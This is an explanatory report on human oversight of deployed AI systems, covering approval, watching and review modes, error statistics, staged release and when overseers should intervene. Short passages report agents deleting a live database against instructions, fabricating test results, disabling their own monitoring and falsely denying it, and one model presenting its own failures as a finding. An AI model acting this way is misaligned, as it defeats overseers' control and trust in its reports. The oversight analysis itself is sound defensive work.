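# Human judgement and oversight in the deployment of AI systems

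## What is human oversight, and when do results depend on the person in charge?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does in use and stepping in to correct or stop it when it would otherwise cause harm. A radiologist does this when checking a diagnostic tool's reading of a scan. So does a programmer who reads commands before they are run by an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The practice is older than AI. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production put people in charge of machines that mostly run themselves, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades on what makes that job hard. Organisations now give AI systems important work, and lawmakers have begun to require oversight of some of it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk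 systems.

Appointing someone to oversee an AI system does not guarantee that they will catch its errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

### Developers, deployers, overseers and users

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds the AI system. The deployer puts the system to use in its own work or product, as a hospital does when it installs a scan-reading tool. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system and correct or stop it. The user works with the system, or talks to it, for their own purposes.

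One person can hold two of these roles. Gaube and colleagues discuss an automated insulin pump, whose wearer is both its user and its first overseer. The wearer compares the pump's recommended dose with their own symptoms and their last meal, and can then accept it, override it with a manual dose, check it with a fingerstick test or switch the automation off. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that ordinary users of AI agents also have both roles, since they use the agent for their own ends and have to judge whether each of its steps is safe.

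The word "operator" has several meanings. In human-factors research, it means the person at the controls. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, operators are the companies and individuals that access Claude through a programming interface, typically to build products. An operator in this sense is usually a deployer and may not be at the controls, since Anthropic adds that operators often do not follow the conversation in real time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, calls the same kind of customer a "developer". The AI Act's definition of "operator", given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is broader still and covers six kinds of party, including importers and distributors.

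### Operator-dependent setups

The phrase "operator-dependent" uses "operator" in its older sense of a person who runs a system. The results of an operator-dependent setup depend on the skill and choices of the people running it, as well as on the system.

Ultrasound is the familiar example of a method whose results depend on the examiner. The examiner moves and tilts a probe on the patient's skin until the organ is visible, and usually interprets the picture immediately. Two examiners with the same machine and the same patient can reach different findings, and a colleague who looks at the saved images later cannot see anything the first examiner did not scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for the provision of an ultrasound service* (2014) describe the method as "highly operator-dependent" and its skills as slow to acquire. CT depends less on the examiner, because the scanner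 records the whole region and a second radiologist can interpret the same images again.

The results of using a coding agent, which writes and runs software on a person's instructions, can depend on who supervises it, just as the results of an ultrasound scan can depend on who operates the machine. Suppose two programmers give the same agent the same job. One reads the commands as they appear, notices that the agent is about to edit the wrong files, and stops it. The other lets it run, sees the tests pass, and releases software with a defect that the tests don't cover.

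Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that supervision does vary in this way. New users approve all of the agent's steps in advance in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Experienced users delegate more but also interrupt more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's report on the same study, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as small. These figures do not measure the quality of the resulting software. Programming skill also does not guarantee good oversight. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct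 once it had passed its tests.

A deployer who buys such a system based on its test scores has therefore measured only part of what will determine the outcome, which also depends on who supervises the system and how.

### What counts as oversight

Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework after a 2025 seminar that brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Interventions range from correcting one output to retraining the system. A bystander who happens to notice a mistake is not exercising oversight under this definition, because someone must assign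 the job and train the person who does it.

The last and most demanding part of the definition is that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. To show that its oversight works, a hospital would therefore need some evidence of what happens to patients with and without it. A signature on every report would not be enough.

The framework separates a task from the oversight of that task. Its main example is a tool for detecting bleeding in CT scans of the head. The task layer contains everything that goes into the diagnosis: the scan, the tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, the radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the image, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains the people who look for failures in that work, along with their software and the time and authority the hospital gives them.

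Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer again, into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The reporting radiologist compares the tool's flag with the image and the patient's history, and overrides it if it is wrong.
- Systemic oversight deals with patterns. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review alert rates and clusters of overrides, perhaps weekly or monthly, and can restrict the tool, suspend it or have it retrained.
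- Compliance oversight enforces law and contracts. Compliance officers and regulators work from audits and reports of adverse events, and can order retraining or withdraw certification.

A radiologist who reads one scan at a time has little chance of noticing that the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. A monthly review can find that pattern, but too late to help a patient scanned this morning. The layers of oversight therefore need to be connected, so that the radiologist can report a run of odd results to people with the power to change the system. The boundaries between layers are not exact. Under the general definition, compliance officers monitor in real time, while in the head-CT example they work through periodic audits and incident reports.

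The same paper sets out three standards for oversight. The lowest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In the CT example, the radiologist reads the scan unaided when the images never reach the AI server, or when recent surgery has changed the anatomy in ways the tool handles badly. Error detection is harder because the tool gives an answer that looks normal and the radiologist has to recognise that it is wrong. The highest standard is synergy, where the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. This requires the radiologist to correct the tool's errors without overriding its correct answers, which would add new errors.

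This framework is conceptual, and so is its support so far. The paper applies it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding that risk on paper is useful, but nobody in these exercises measured whether harm fell.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can supervise a running system by approving each action before it happens, by watching and interrupting, or by reviewing the work afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approving from watching by what happens if the person does nothing. An approver is a "gate", because the process stops without their consent, while a watcher is a "switch", because the process continues unless they act. Approving is commonly called "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop", though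 many writers use these labels loosely.

When someone reviews an output after it has taken effect, they can change only what the system does next. A check can be delayed without belonging to this category. If a bank holds a day's automated loan decisions until someone has looked through them, that person can still stop a bad one, so Baum and Laux would class this as watching with a time lag.

All three modes share some requirements. Gaube and colleagues list five: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, the overseer must interpret it correctly, the overseer must have the skill and authority to act, and a workable intervention must exist. The modes differ in which of these is hardest to meet.

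**Approving before each action** requires a new judgment each time, about something that has not happened yet. Mitchell and colleagues write that the approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, and keep track of the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions. What the person can check also depends on what is in the approval prompt, the request to permit the next action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command. If the agent does something irreversible before it asks, the prompt only notifies the person.

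The number of prompts is a further burden. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue. The company was arguing for a product change it made in August 2026, when a mode with fewer interruptions became the default on several plans.

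Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight. This is compatible with the head-CT example, in which the overseer is the radiologist who signs the report, if the signature is the gate and the checking before it is the oversight, because a radiologist can sign without checking.

**Watching and interrupting** spares the person constant decisions but requires them to stay attentive for long periods when little happens, which people are bad at. They also need to see the warning sign while there is still time to act on it. AI agents often produce too much to follow. Mitchell and colleagues describe reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A watcher who can't keep up can still stop the agent, but can't tell when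 to do so.

**Reviewing afterwards** gives the overseer time to think, but it requires patience with repetitive material and a way for findings to change the system. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors read anonymised logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. Their feedback went into the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to establish its quality. A new filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing with fellow tutors made it less lonely, but the tutors still doubted their impact. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this problem is, but it does show that redesigning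 the screen may not help when reviewers' feedback does not reach the system.

People can also set limits before the system starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes rules, constraints and conditions for escalation that a person specifies in advance. These are meant for agents that act too quickly or too often for anyone to follow. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show how these arrangements can coexist. In their example, the driver confirms each lane change and can overrule the route at any time. The driver cannot intervene in an emergency stop, but may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

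### Hits, false alarms and base rates

In every one of these modes, the overseer tries to tell wrong outputs from right ones on incomplete evidence. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a method psychologists developed to analyse how observers judge whether a signal is present. Three rates describe this monitoring. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags by mistake.

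Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of which are faulty, and a reviewer flags 80% of the faulty outputs and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Output is correct | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The reviewer catches four in five errors, but only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, point to a real error. If the system improves until the base rate of errors is 1%, the same reviewer catches 8 out of 10 errors and raises 99 false alarms, so only about one flag in thirteen is right. The share of correct flags falls because errors are rarer, even though the reviewer is just as accurate.

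Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. In the table, the reviewer judges 895 of the 1,000 outputs correctly. Someone who approved every output without looking would judge 950 correctly but catch no errors. Which reviewer is better for the deployer depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

Anthropic's 97% approval figure is hard to interpret without these quantities. At that rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts. If 30 of the 1,000 actions were harmful and users refused all of those, their hit rate was 100%. If 100 were harmful, their hit rate was at most 30%. If users refused 30 at random, they caught about 3% of the harmful actions, whatever the base rate. A deployer has to know which actions were harmful to tell these cases apart.

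## How should a deployer decide what to hand over when reliability is uncertain?

A deployer has to choose which tasks to give an AI system before seeing it do much of the work. At that point, they rarely know how often the system makes errors on their own cases. They also have to judge how much harm an error would do, and whether errors will occur one at a time or in clusters.

In an invented example, an online shop is considering an AI agent for refunds. It receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Of these, 9,000 are for $100 or less, and a wrong payment on one of these costs the shop $50 on average. The other 1,000 are for larger sums, and a wrong payment on one of those costs $700 on average. Staff cost $4 per request and the agent would cost 50 cents, so the shop would save $3.50 on every request it hands over.

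If the agent gets 1% of the small requests wrong on average, it might make about 90 unconnected mistakes a month, costing the shop $4,500. Or it might work perfectly in most months but have a 1% chance each month of misreading the refund policy and getting all 9,000 requests wrong, costing $450,000. The average monthly loss is the same in both cases, but the shop could treat the scattered mistakes as a running cost, while one month of getting every request wrong might close it.

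### Why published scores do not settle the error rate

Developers report how their models score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, but a deployer's own tasks can be quite different. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, looked for this difference by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye found in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

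The missing 35% can include the hardest part of a job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. A high place on the index therefore did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work to its standard. Epoch's results also do not predict how a model would handle refunds, so the shop needs to run its own trial.

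A high average can also hide inconsistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of one original and three close variants. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each model and calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 86% of families.

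Small differences in single-try accuracy can become large ones under this test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on 16 in a row. Much of the increase is arithmetic, because one wrong answer fails the whole family.

The pattern of a model's errors matters too. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors were on a few prompts it got wrong on nearly every try. These errors are easier to manage, since a deployer can find the difficult cases in testing and send them to a person. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model always failed and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

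Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of their test models had already failed, so these scores do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Their results do show that a deployer cannot work out consistency from a single-try score.

A deployer also cannot rely on its own sense of which cases are easy. In the same study, people were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the order was reversed for the models. Prompts that all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than prompts that only three had solved. A manager at the shop who finds a set of refund requests simple therefore learns little about how well the agent will handle them.

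### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the shop picks 300 past requests at random and has the agent decide each one without paying anything. Staff compare the agent's decisions with the correct ones and find no errors. How high could the agent's true error rate still be?

Call the error rate p and assume that each request is independent of the others. The chance of n requests with no error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

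(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, which would mean 100 failures in 10,000 tasks.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
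| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound means that an agent with an error rate above 1% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing 300 runs without an error. It is not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. If the trial turns up errors, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

The bound also applies only to the kind of case the shop sampled. About 270 of the 300 requests would be small and 30 large. The bound is 1.1% for the small requests but still 10% for the large ones, where mistakes cost the most.

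### What breaks the estimate

A trial is only as reliable as the checking behind it. If the staff who compare the decisions notice only 80% of errors, the bound on the error rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or from 1% to 1.25% after 300 runs. Silent defects, which leave no visible sign, are the most harmful here because they make a bad trial look good.

The cases can change, and requests from a quiet month may not resemble those that arrive after Christmas. Once some customers also learn which stories persuade the agent, its error rate on new requests will be higher than any rate the shop measured on old ones.

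The system can also change after a deployer has tested it. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A deployer that had tested the older model would then have been running a model it had not tested. Changing a setting can have a similar effect. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort (how much it works out before answering), the share of families with 16 correct answers in a row fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

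Finally, errors may not be independent. An agent often reads its own earlier mistake as fact, which can lead to further mistakes. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's earlier errors help to predict its later ones, using records of coding agents at work and of agents doing multi-step tasks with conflicting goals. In both sets, a statistical model that accounted for past errors made better predictions than one that ignored them. The evidence is preliminary because the coding sessions used to test the predictions contained only 52 errors, and the labels for those errors were provisional.

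A trial provides less evidence when errors tend to occur together. If the shop's 300 requests came from 30 sessions of ten, and an error in a session tended to spoil all ten, the shop would have closer to 30 independent observations than 300. The bound would then be near 10%. Starting every request in a fresh session would stop mistakes from carrying over, but it would not prevent errors with a shared cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy.

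A second AI model that checks the first may not be independent of it either. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused few errors.

### Severity, reversibility and detectability

A deployer needs more than a good estimate of the error rate to decide what to hand over. The decision also depends on how large the loss from an error would be, whether the deployer can undo it, and how likely someone is to notice it in time.

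If a shop's agent wrongly refuses to pay a customer, the customer will usually complain and the shop can then pay, but a customer who is wrongly paid has no reason to write in. A shop that judged the agent by complaints would therefore see most of the errors it can easily fix and few of those that cost it money.

A log may contain evidence of an error that no one acts on. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents notice and correct their mistakes. The results do suggest that a deployer should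 not count an error as detectable just because the log contains evidence of it, since someone other than the agent has to read that evidence.

Errors are also hard to undo. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world, and they point to cases in which restored agents can repeat payments they have already made. Conventional payment software attaches a key to each request to recognise repeats, but an agent writes the request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old key. The shop would do better to have its payment system allow only one refund per order, whatever the request looks like.

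Applied to the shop, these considerations give different answers for different parts of the same job:

| Action | Loss if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Who would notice? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for staff to send | Small | Yes, before sending | The person who reads the draft | Hand over |
| Refund $100 or less | $50 on average | Rarely worth the effort | Only an auditor | Hand over, with limits and audits |
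| Refund more than $100 | $700 on average | Sometimes | Only an auditor | Agent proposes, staff approve |
| Change the refund policy | Could affect every order | Not once money has gone out | Perhaps nobody for weeks | Keep with staff |

### Average loss and worst case

One way to decide is to minimise expected loss, which is the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. Let L be the average cost of an error and s the saving per task. Handing over the task pays if p × L is less than s. Replacing p with the upper bound of 3/n shows how many clean runs the deployer needs:

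n > 3L/s

Small refunds require 3 × $50 / $3.50, or about 43 clean runs, and the shop has 270. Even if the error rate were at its upper bound of 1.1%, the agent would make 100 wrong payments a month, which would lose the shop $5,000 while saving it $31,500. Large refunds require 600 clean runs, and the shop has 30. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore 10%, so the shop could lose $70 per request on average to save $3.50.

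Using the upper bound already builds in some caution. A deployer that strictly minimised expected loss would use its best estimate of p instead. If it began by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its estimate after n clean runs would be 1/(n + 2) (Laplace's rule of succession). That gives 0.4% for small refunds and 3% for large ones. The expected loss on a large refund is about $22, still far more than the saving, so both methods lead to the same choice here. Both also assume that staff make no errors. If staff wrongly pay some requests too, the calculation should include only the agent's additional errors.

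The other approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely each outcome is. It suits decisions where a single failure could ruin the deployer or injure someone, or where nobody can give a credible probability. Expected loss suits decisions with many small, unconnected errors, because the actual total will be close to the average. Guarding against the worst case in every decision would rule out almost any delegation, including delegation to people, since someone can always imagine a disaster.

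The shop can use both by first limiting the worst loss to something it can survive, and then minimising expected loss within that limit. Small refunds come to about $15,000 on a normal day. If the payment system stops the agent at $20,000 a day and staff check the accounts each morning, a misreading of the policy that affects every request would cost about $15,000 on a normal day, and at most $20,000 on a busy one, before someone could step in. Without these safeguards, the same error would cost about $450,000 if it went unnoticed for a month.

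### Narrow permissions

A limit like this works only if the agent cannot exceed it. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it to restrict its changes. The instructions were clear enough, but the agent could still delete the database. Yan and colleagues report that the agent had earlier made up data and test results, and that after the deletion it wrongly said recovery was impossible. They call permissions and the separation of test systems from live ones "the first line of defense", and treat closer supervision as a way to handle the remaining risks.

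Instructions can also be unclear in ways their writers don't notice. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence that it has stayed within its limits, so the deployer needs a log that the agent cannot alter.

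For the shop, narrow permissions mean that the payment system rejects any refund that is over $100, exceeds the price of the order, or goes to a card other than the one the customer used. The agent needs only read access to the refund policy. These restrictions hold even if a customer manipulates the agent or the agent misunderstands its instructions.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gave deployers similar advice in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data in advance, and define when a person must give approval. It also recommends baseline testing before deployment.

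### Staged release and stopping rules

More testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. For small refunds, another 300 clean runs on old requests would change nothing, because the shop already has far more than it needs. For large refunds, 570 more clean runs would bring the total to 600 and lower the upper bound to the break-even rate of 0.5%. At 1,000 large requests a month, the agent could complete those runs in about 17 days by making proposals alongside the staff. This would require $285 in fees and some staff time to compare decisions.

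But tests on old cases cannot reveal every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before it restored limited access. Because few people were using the model, the company found these failures while their effects were still limited.

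The shop can do the same by giving the agent a tenth of the small requests, or 900 in the first month, and having staff check every payment. How fast it can expand will depend partly on how many payments staff can check with care. Before the month begins, the shop writes down what will happen next:

- If staff find three wrong payments or fewer, the agent gets all the small requests. With three errors in 900, the upper bound is 7.8/900, or just under 0.9%.
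- If they find four or more, the bound exceeds the 1% that the shop has decided to accept. The agent stays at 900 requests a month while staff look for the cause.
- If the agent reaches its daily limit, tries to refund an order twice or makes two wrong payments for the same reason, the shop switches it off that day. Two errors with one cause suggest that the errors are connected, and then the calculated bound no longer holds.

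Once the agent handles all 9,000 small requests, staff check a random sample of 300 each month. If they find no errors, the upper bound on that month's error rate is 1%. After any change to the model, its settings or the refund policy, the agent goes back to 900 requests, and staff check all of them. These rules determine how much work the agent gets, but not when an overseer should interrupt a run already under way.

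The shop should fix the rules in advance because people can find a reason to excuse almost any failure once a project has a budget and a launch date. Without fixed rules, the team could also repeat the trial until the agent passes by chance. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1%, and after each failed trial the team adjusts the instructions without improving the agent, then starts a new trial of 300 requests. Each trial has a 5% chance of showing no errors, so the chance of at least one clean trial in ten is about 40%. If the team reports only that trial, the 3/n bound is invalid.

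### Does caution cost too much?

Testing delays real benefits, which is a good argument against doing so much of it for small refunds. Each month of delay costs the shop $31,500 in savings, more than six times the $5,000 it would lose at the upper bound. Customers also wait longer for their money. It would therefore be an expensive mistake to require 3,000 clean runs before handing $20 refunds to the AI.

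Epoch's experience supports accepting lower reliability for some tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate would be too low for payments, but it is good enough for charts because a person can quickly spot a bad one and ask for another.

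A cautious deployer can also hold AI to a standard that people do not meet, and so keep work for staff that the AI would do better. In Humanity's First Exam, individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the original prompts, while the best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries across the full set. The comparison favours the people, because the researchers kept only prompt families whose original prompt at least three of the four testers solved.

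The savings can be smaller than they look, though. Hong and colleagues note that output which meets 65% of the criteria can be useful, but a person still needs to find and fix each mistake. If staff spent $3 checking each small refund, the saving on each would fall from $3.50 to 50 cents. For large refunds, the 17 extra days of testing would cost the shop about $2,000 in savings. That is low compared with the loss of up to $70,000 a month that 30 clean runs cannot rule out.

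## When should an overseer step in?

While an AI system is running, its overseer has to decide, often many times a day, whether to leave it alone. Stepping in can prevent harm, but it takes time and can spoil work that was going well. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability of harm if the overseer does nothing.
- L is the loss if the harm happens.
- e is the share of that loss that intervening would avert.
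- C is the cost of intervening, including the overseer's time, the delay and any good work it spoils.

If the overseer does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. Intervening lowers it to p × L × (1 − e) but adds C. The overseer should therefore intervene when

p × L × e > C

Dividing both sides by L × e turns this into a threshold for the probability: p > C / (L × e).

Under this rule, an overseer can be right to step in even when the system is probably working correctly. Similarly, a driver is right to brake when a ball rolls into the road, even though a child usually doesn't follow it, because braking only delays the trip by a few seconds and failing to brake could kill a child.

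The overseer and the deployer may disagree on C. Gaube and colleagues include an overseer's risk tolerance and sense of responsibility among the factors that determine whether they can act. An overseer who expects to be blamed for every needless stoppage but not for missed errors will step in less often than the deployer would want.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to make changes to its online booking system. A serious error costs $5,000, and 0.5% of changes contain one. Monitoring software raises an alarm for 90% of faulty changes (its hit rate) and 5% of sound ones (its false-alarm rate).

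Out of 10,000 changes, 50 are faulty, and the alarm flags 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 sound changes. The chance that a flagged change is faulty is therefore 45 in 543, or 8.3%.

An engineer can check a change for $100. If the check always finds the error in time, e is 1 and the threshold is $100 / $5,000, or 2%, so an alarm justifies a check. Shutting the agent down costs $1,000 in lost work, which puts the threshold at 20%, too high for one alarm to justify a shutdown.

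| What the overseer knows | Chance of error | Expected loss if nobody acts | $100 check (threshold 2%) | $1,000 shutdown (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raised no alarm | 0.05% | $3 | No | No |
| No monitor has looked at the change | 0.5% | $25 | No | No |
| One monitor raised an alarm | 8.3% | $415 | Yes | No |
| Two independent monitors raised alarms | 62% | $3,100 | Yes | Yes |

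The last row applies only if the second monitor is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. If both monitors tend to make mistakes on the same changes, a second alarm adds much less information.

The overseer should therefore respond more strongly as the evidence grows, from looking at the change to pausing the agent, correcting its work or stopping it. The overseer can also use a cheap response to find out whether an expensive one is necessary. If the engineer checks after each alarm and shuts the agent down only if they find an error, the average cost is $100 plus 8.3% of $1,000, or $183. Ignoring the alarm would cost $415 on average. Even after two alarms, checking first costs about $720 on average, still less than an immediate shutdown.

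Checking an agent while it runs is enough only if little of the harm would occur during the check. Suppose the check takes an hour and costs $100, and a faulty change would do 60% of its damage in that time. Checking while the agent runs then averts only 40% of the $415 expected loss, or $166. If pausing the agent for the hour costs another $100, the company spends $200 to avert the whole $415, so it should pause the agent first.

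### Good work that an intervention spoils

An intervention can ruin a run only if that run would otherwise have succeeded, so this part of C matters most when the system is usually right. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this part can be by running AI agents on the same tasks with and without a "critic", a small AI model that predicts whether a run will fail.

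They call the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues r, and the share of succeeding runs that it ruins d. If p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, intervening raises the success rate when p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, or

p > d / (r + d)

This is the same rule as before, for the case where every task is worth the same and spoiled work is the only cost.

Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning for the agent to read.

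The results depended heavily on the agent. On question-answering tasks, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% under the least harmful version of the intervention, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70.3% under its best version. On simulated household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed, the critic helped a little, raising Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have added only 4 to 8 percentage points, because the agents often could not use a correction halfway through a task.

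They recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before deploying it. In their household-task pilot, the intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of succeeding ones. At those rates, it helps only if the agent would otherwise fail more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. The 56% is based on few cases, since only about one run in ten succeeded without the intervention.

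The critic never told the agent what was wrong. A person who explains the mistake might rescue more runs and ruin fewer, so these rates do not apply to human overseers. Still, they show that a deployer can't judge an intervention by how accurately someone predicts failure.

### Acting now or waiting

An overseer who waits can get more evidence, such as a failed test or a customer's complaint, but the harm may grow or become impossible to undo in the meantime. Waiting makes sense only if the new evidence could change the decision while there is still harm to prevent.

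Suppose no engineer is free to check the booking system. After the first alarm, the overseer can shut the agent down at a cost of $1,000, ignore the alarm at an expected cost of $415, or wait for the second monitor to finish its scan. If the overseer waits and shuts the agent down only if the second monitor also raises an alarm, the average cost is about $162, of which $121 comes from shutdowns and $41 from errors the second monitor misses.

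That figure holds only if the scan finishes before any damage is done. If half the damage from a faulty change occurs during the scan, the average cost of waiting rises to about $349. Once that share reaches two-thirds, waiting is no better than ignoring the alarm.

How long an overseer can wait before stepping in depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that overspends by a few dollars an hour can keep running while someone investigates, but one that is about to delete the only copy of a database has to be stopped first. Pausing an agent lets the overseer gather evidence without letting the harm grow, but some tasks can't be interrupted safely. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving records between two databases might leave both incomplete.

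### Errors that make further errors likelier

So far the base rate has been fixed at 0.5%. But an agent's errors can come in clusters, and Yan and colleagues use this possibility as the basis for a theory of when to take back control.

An incident can be a state error, in which the AI gets a fact about the project or its surroundings wrong, or an action error, in which it tries to do something invalid. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, even though an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a setup step was missing, even though the code it had inspected contained that step.

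The theory uses a Hawkes process, a type of model that researchers also use for earthquake aftershocks. It gives the rate at which incidents of type i occur at time t:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(v) + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s, v)

Here μᵢ is the background rate, at which incidents occur without any earlier error. The sum runs over all past incidents, where j is the incident's type and s is when it happened. The function φᵢⱼ is how much that incident still raises the current rate, and it shrinks over time. The variable v is the effort the overseer puts into checking, which by assumption can lower both terms.

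In the paper's simulation, state errors have a background rate of 0.35 per unit of time. Without any checking, one state error immediately raises the rate to 0.75. After one unit of time without further incidents, the rate falls to about 0.43.

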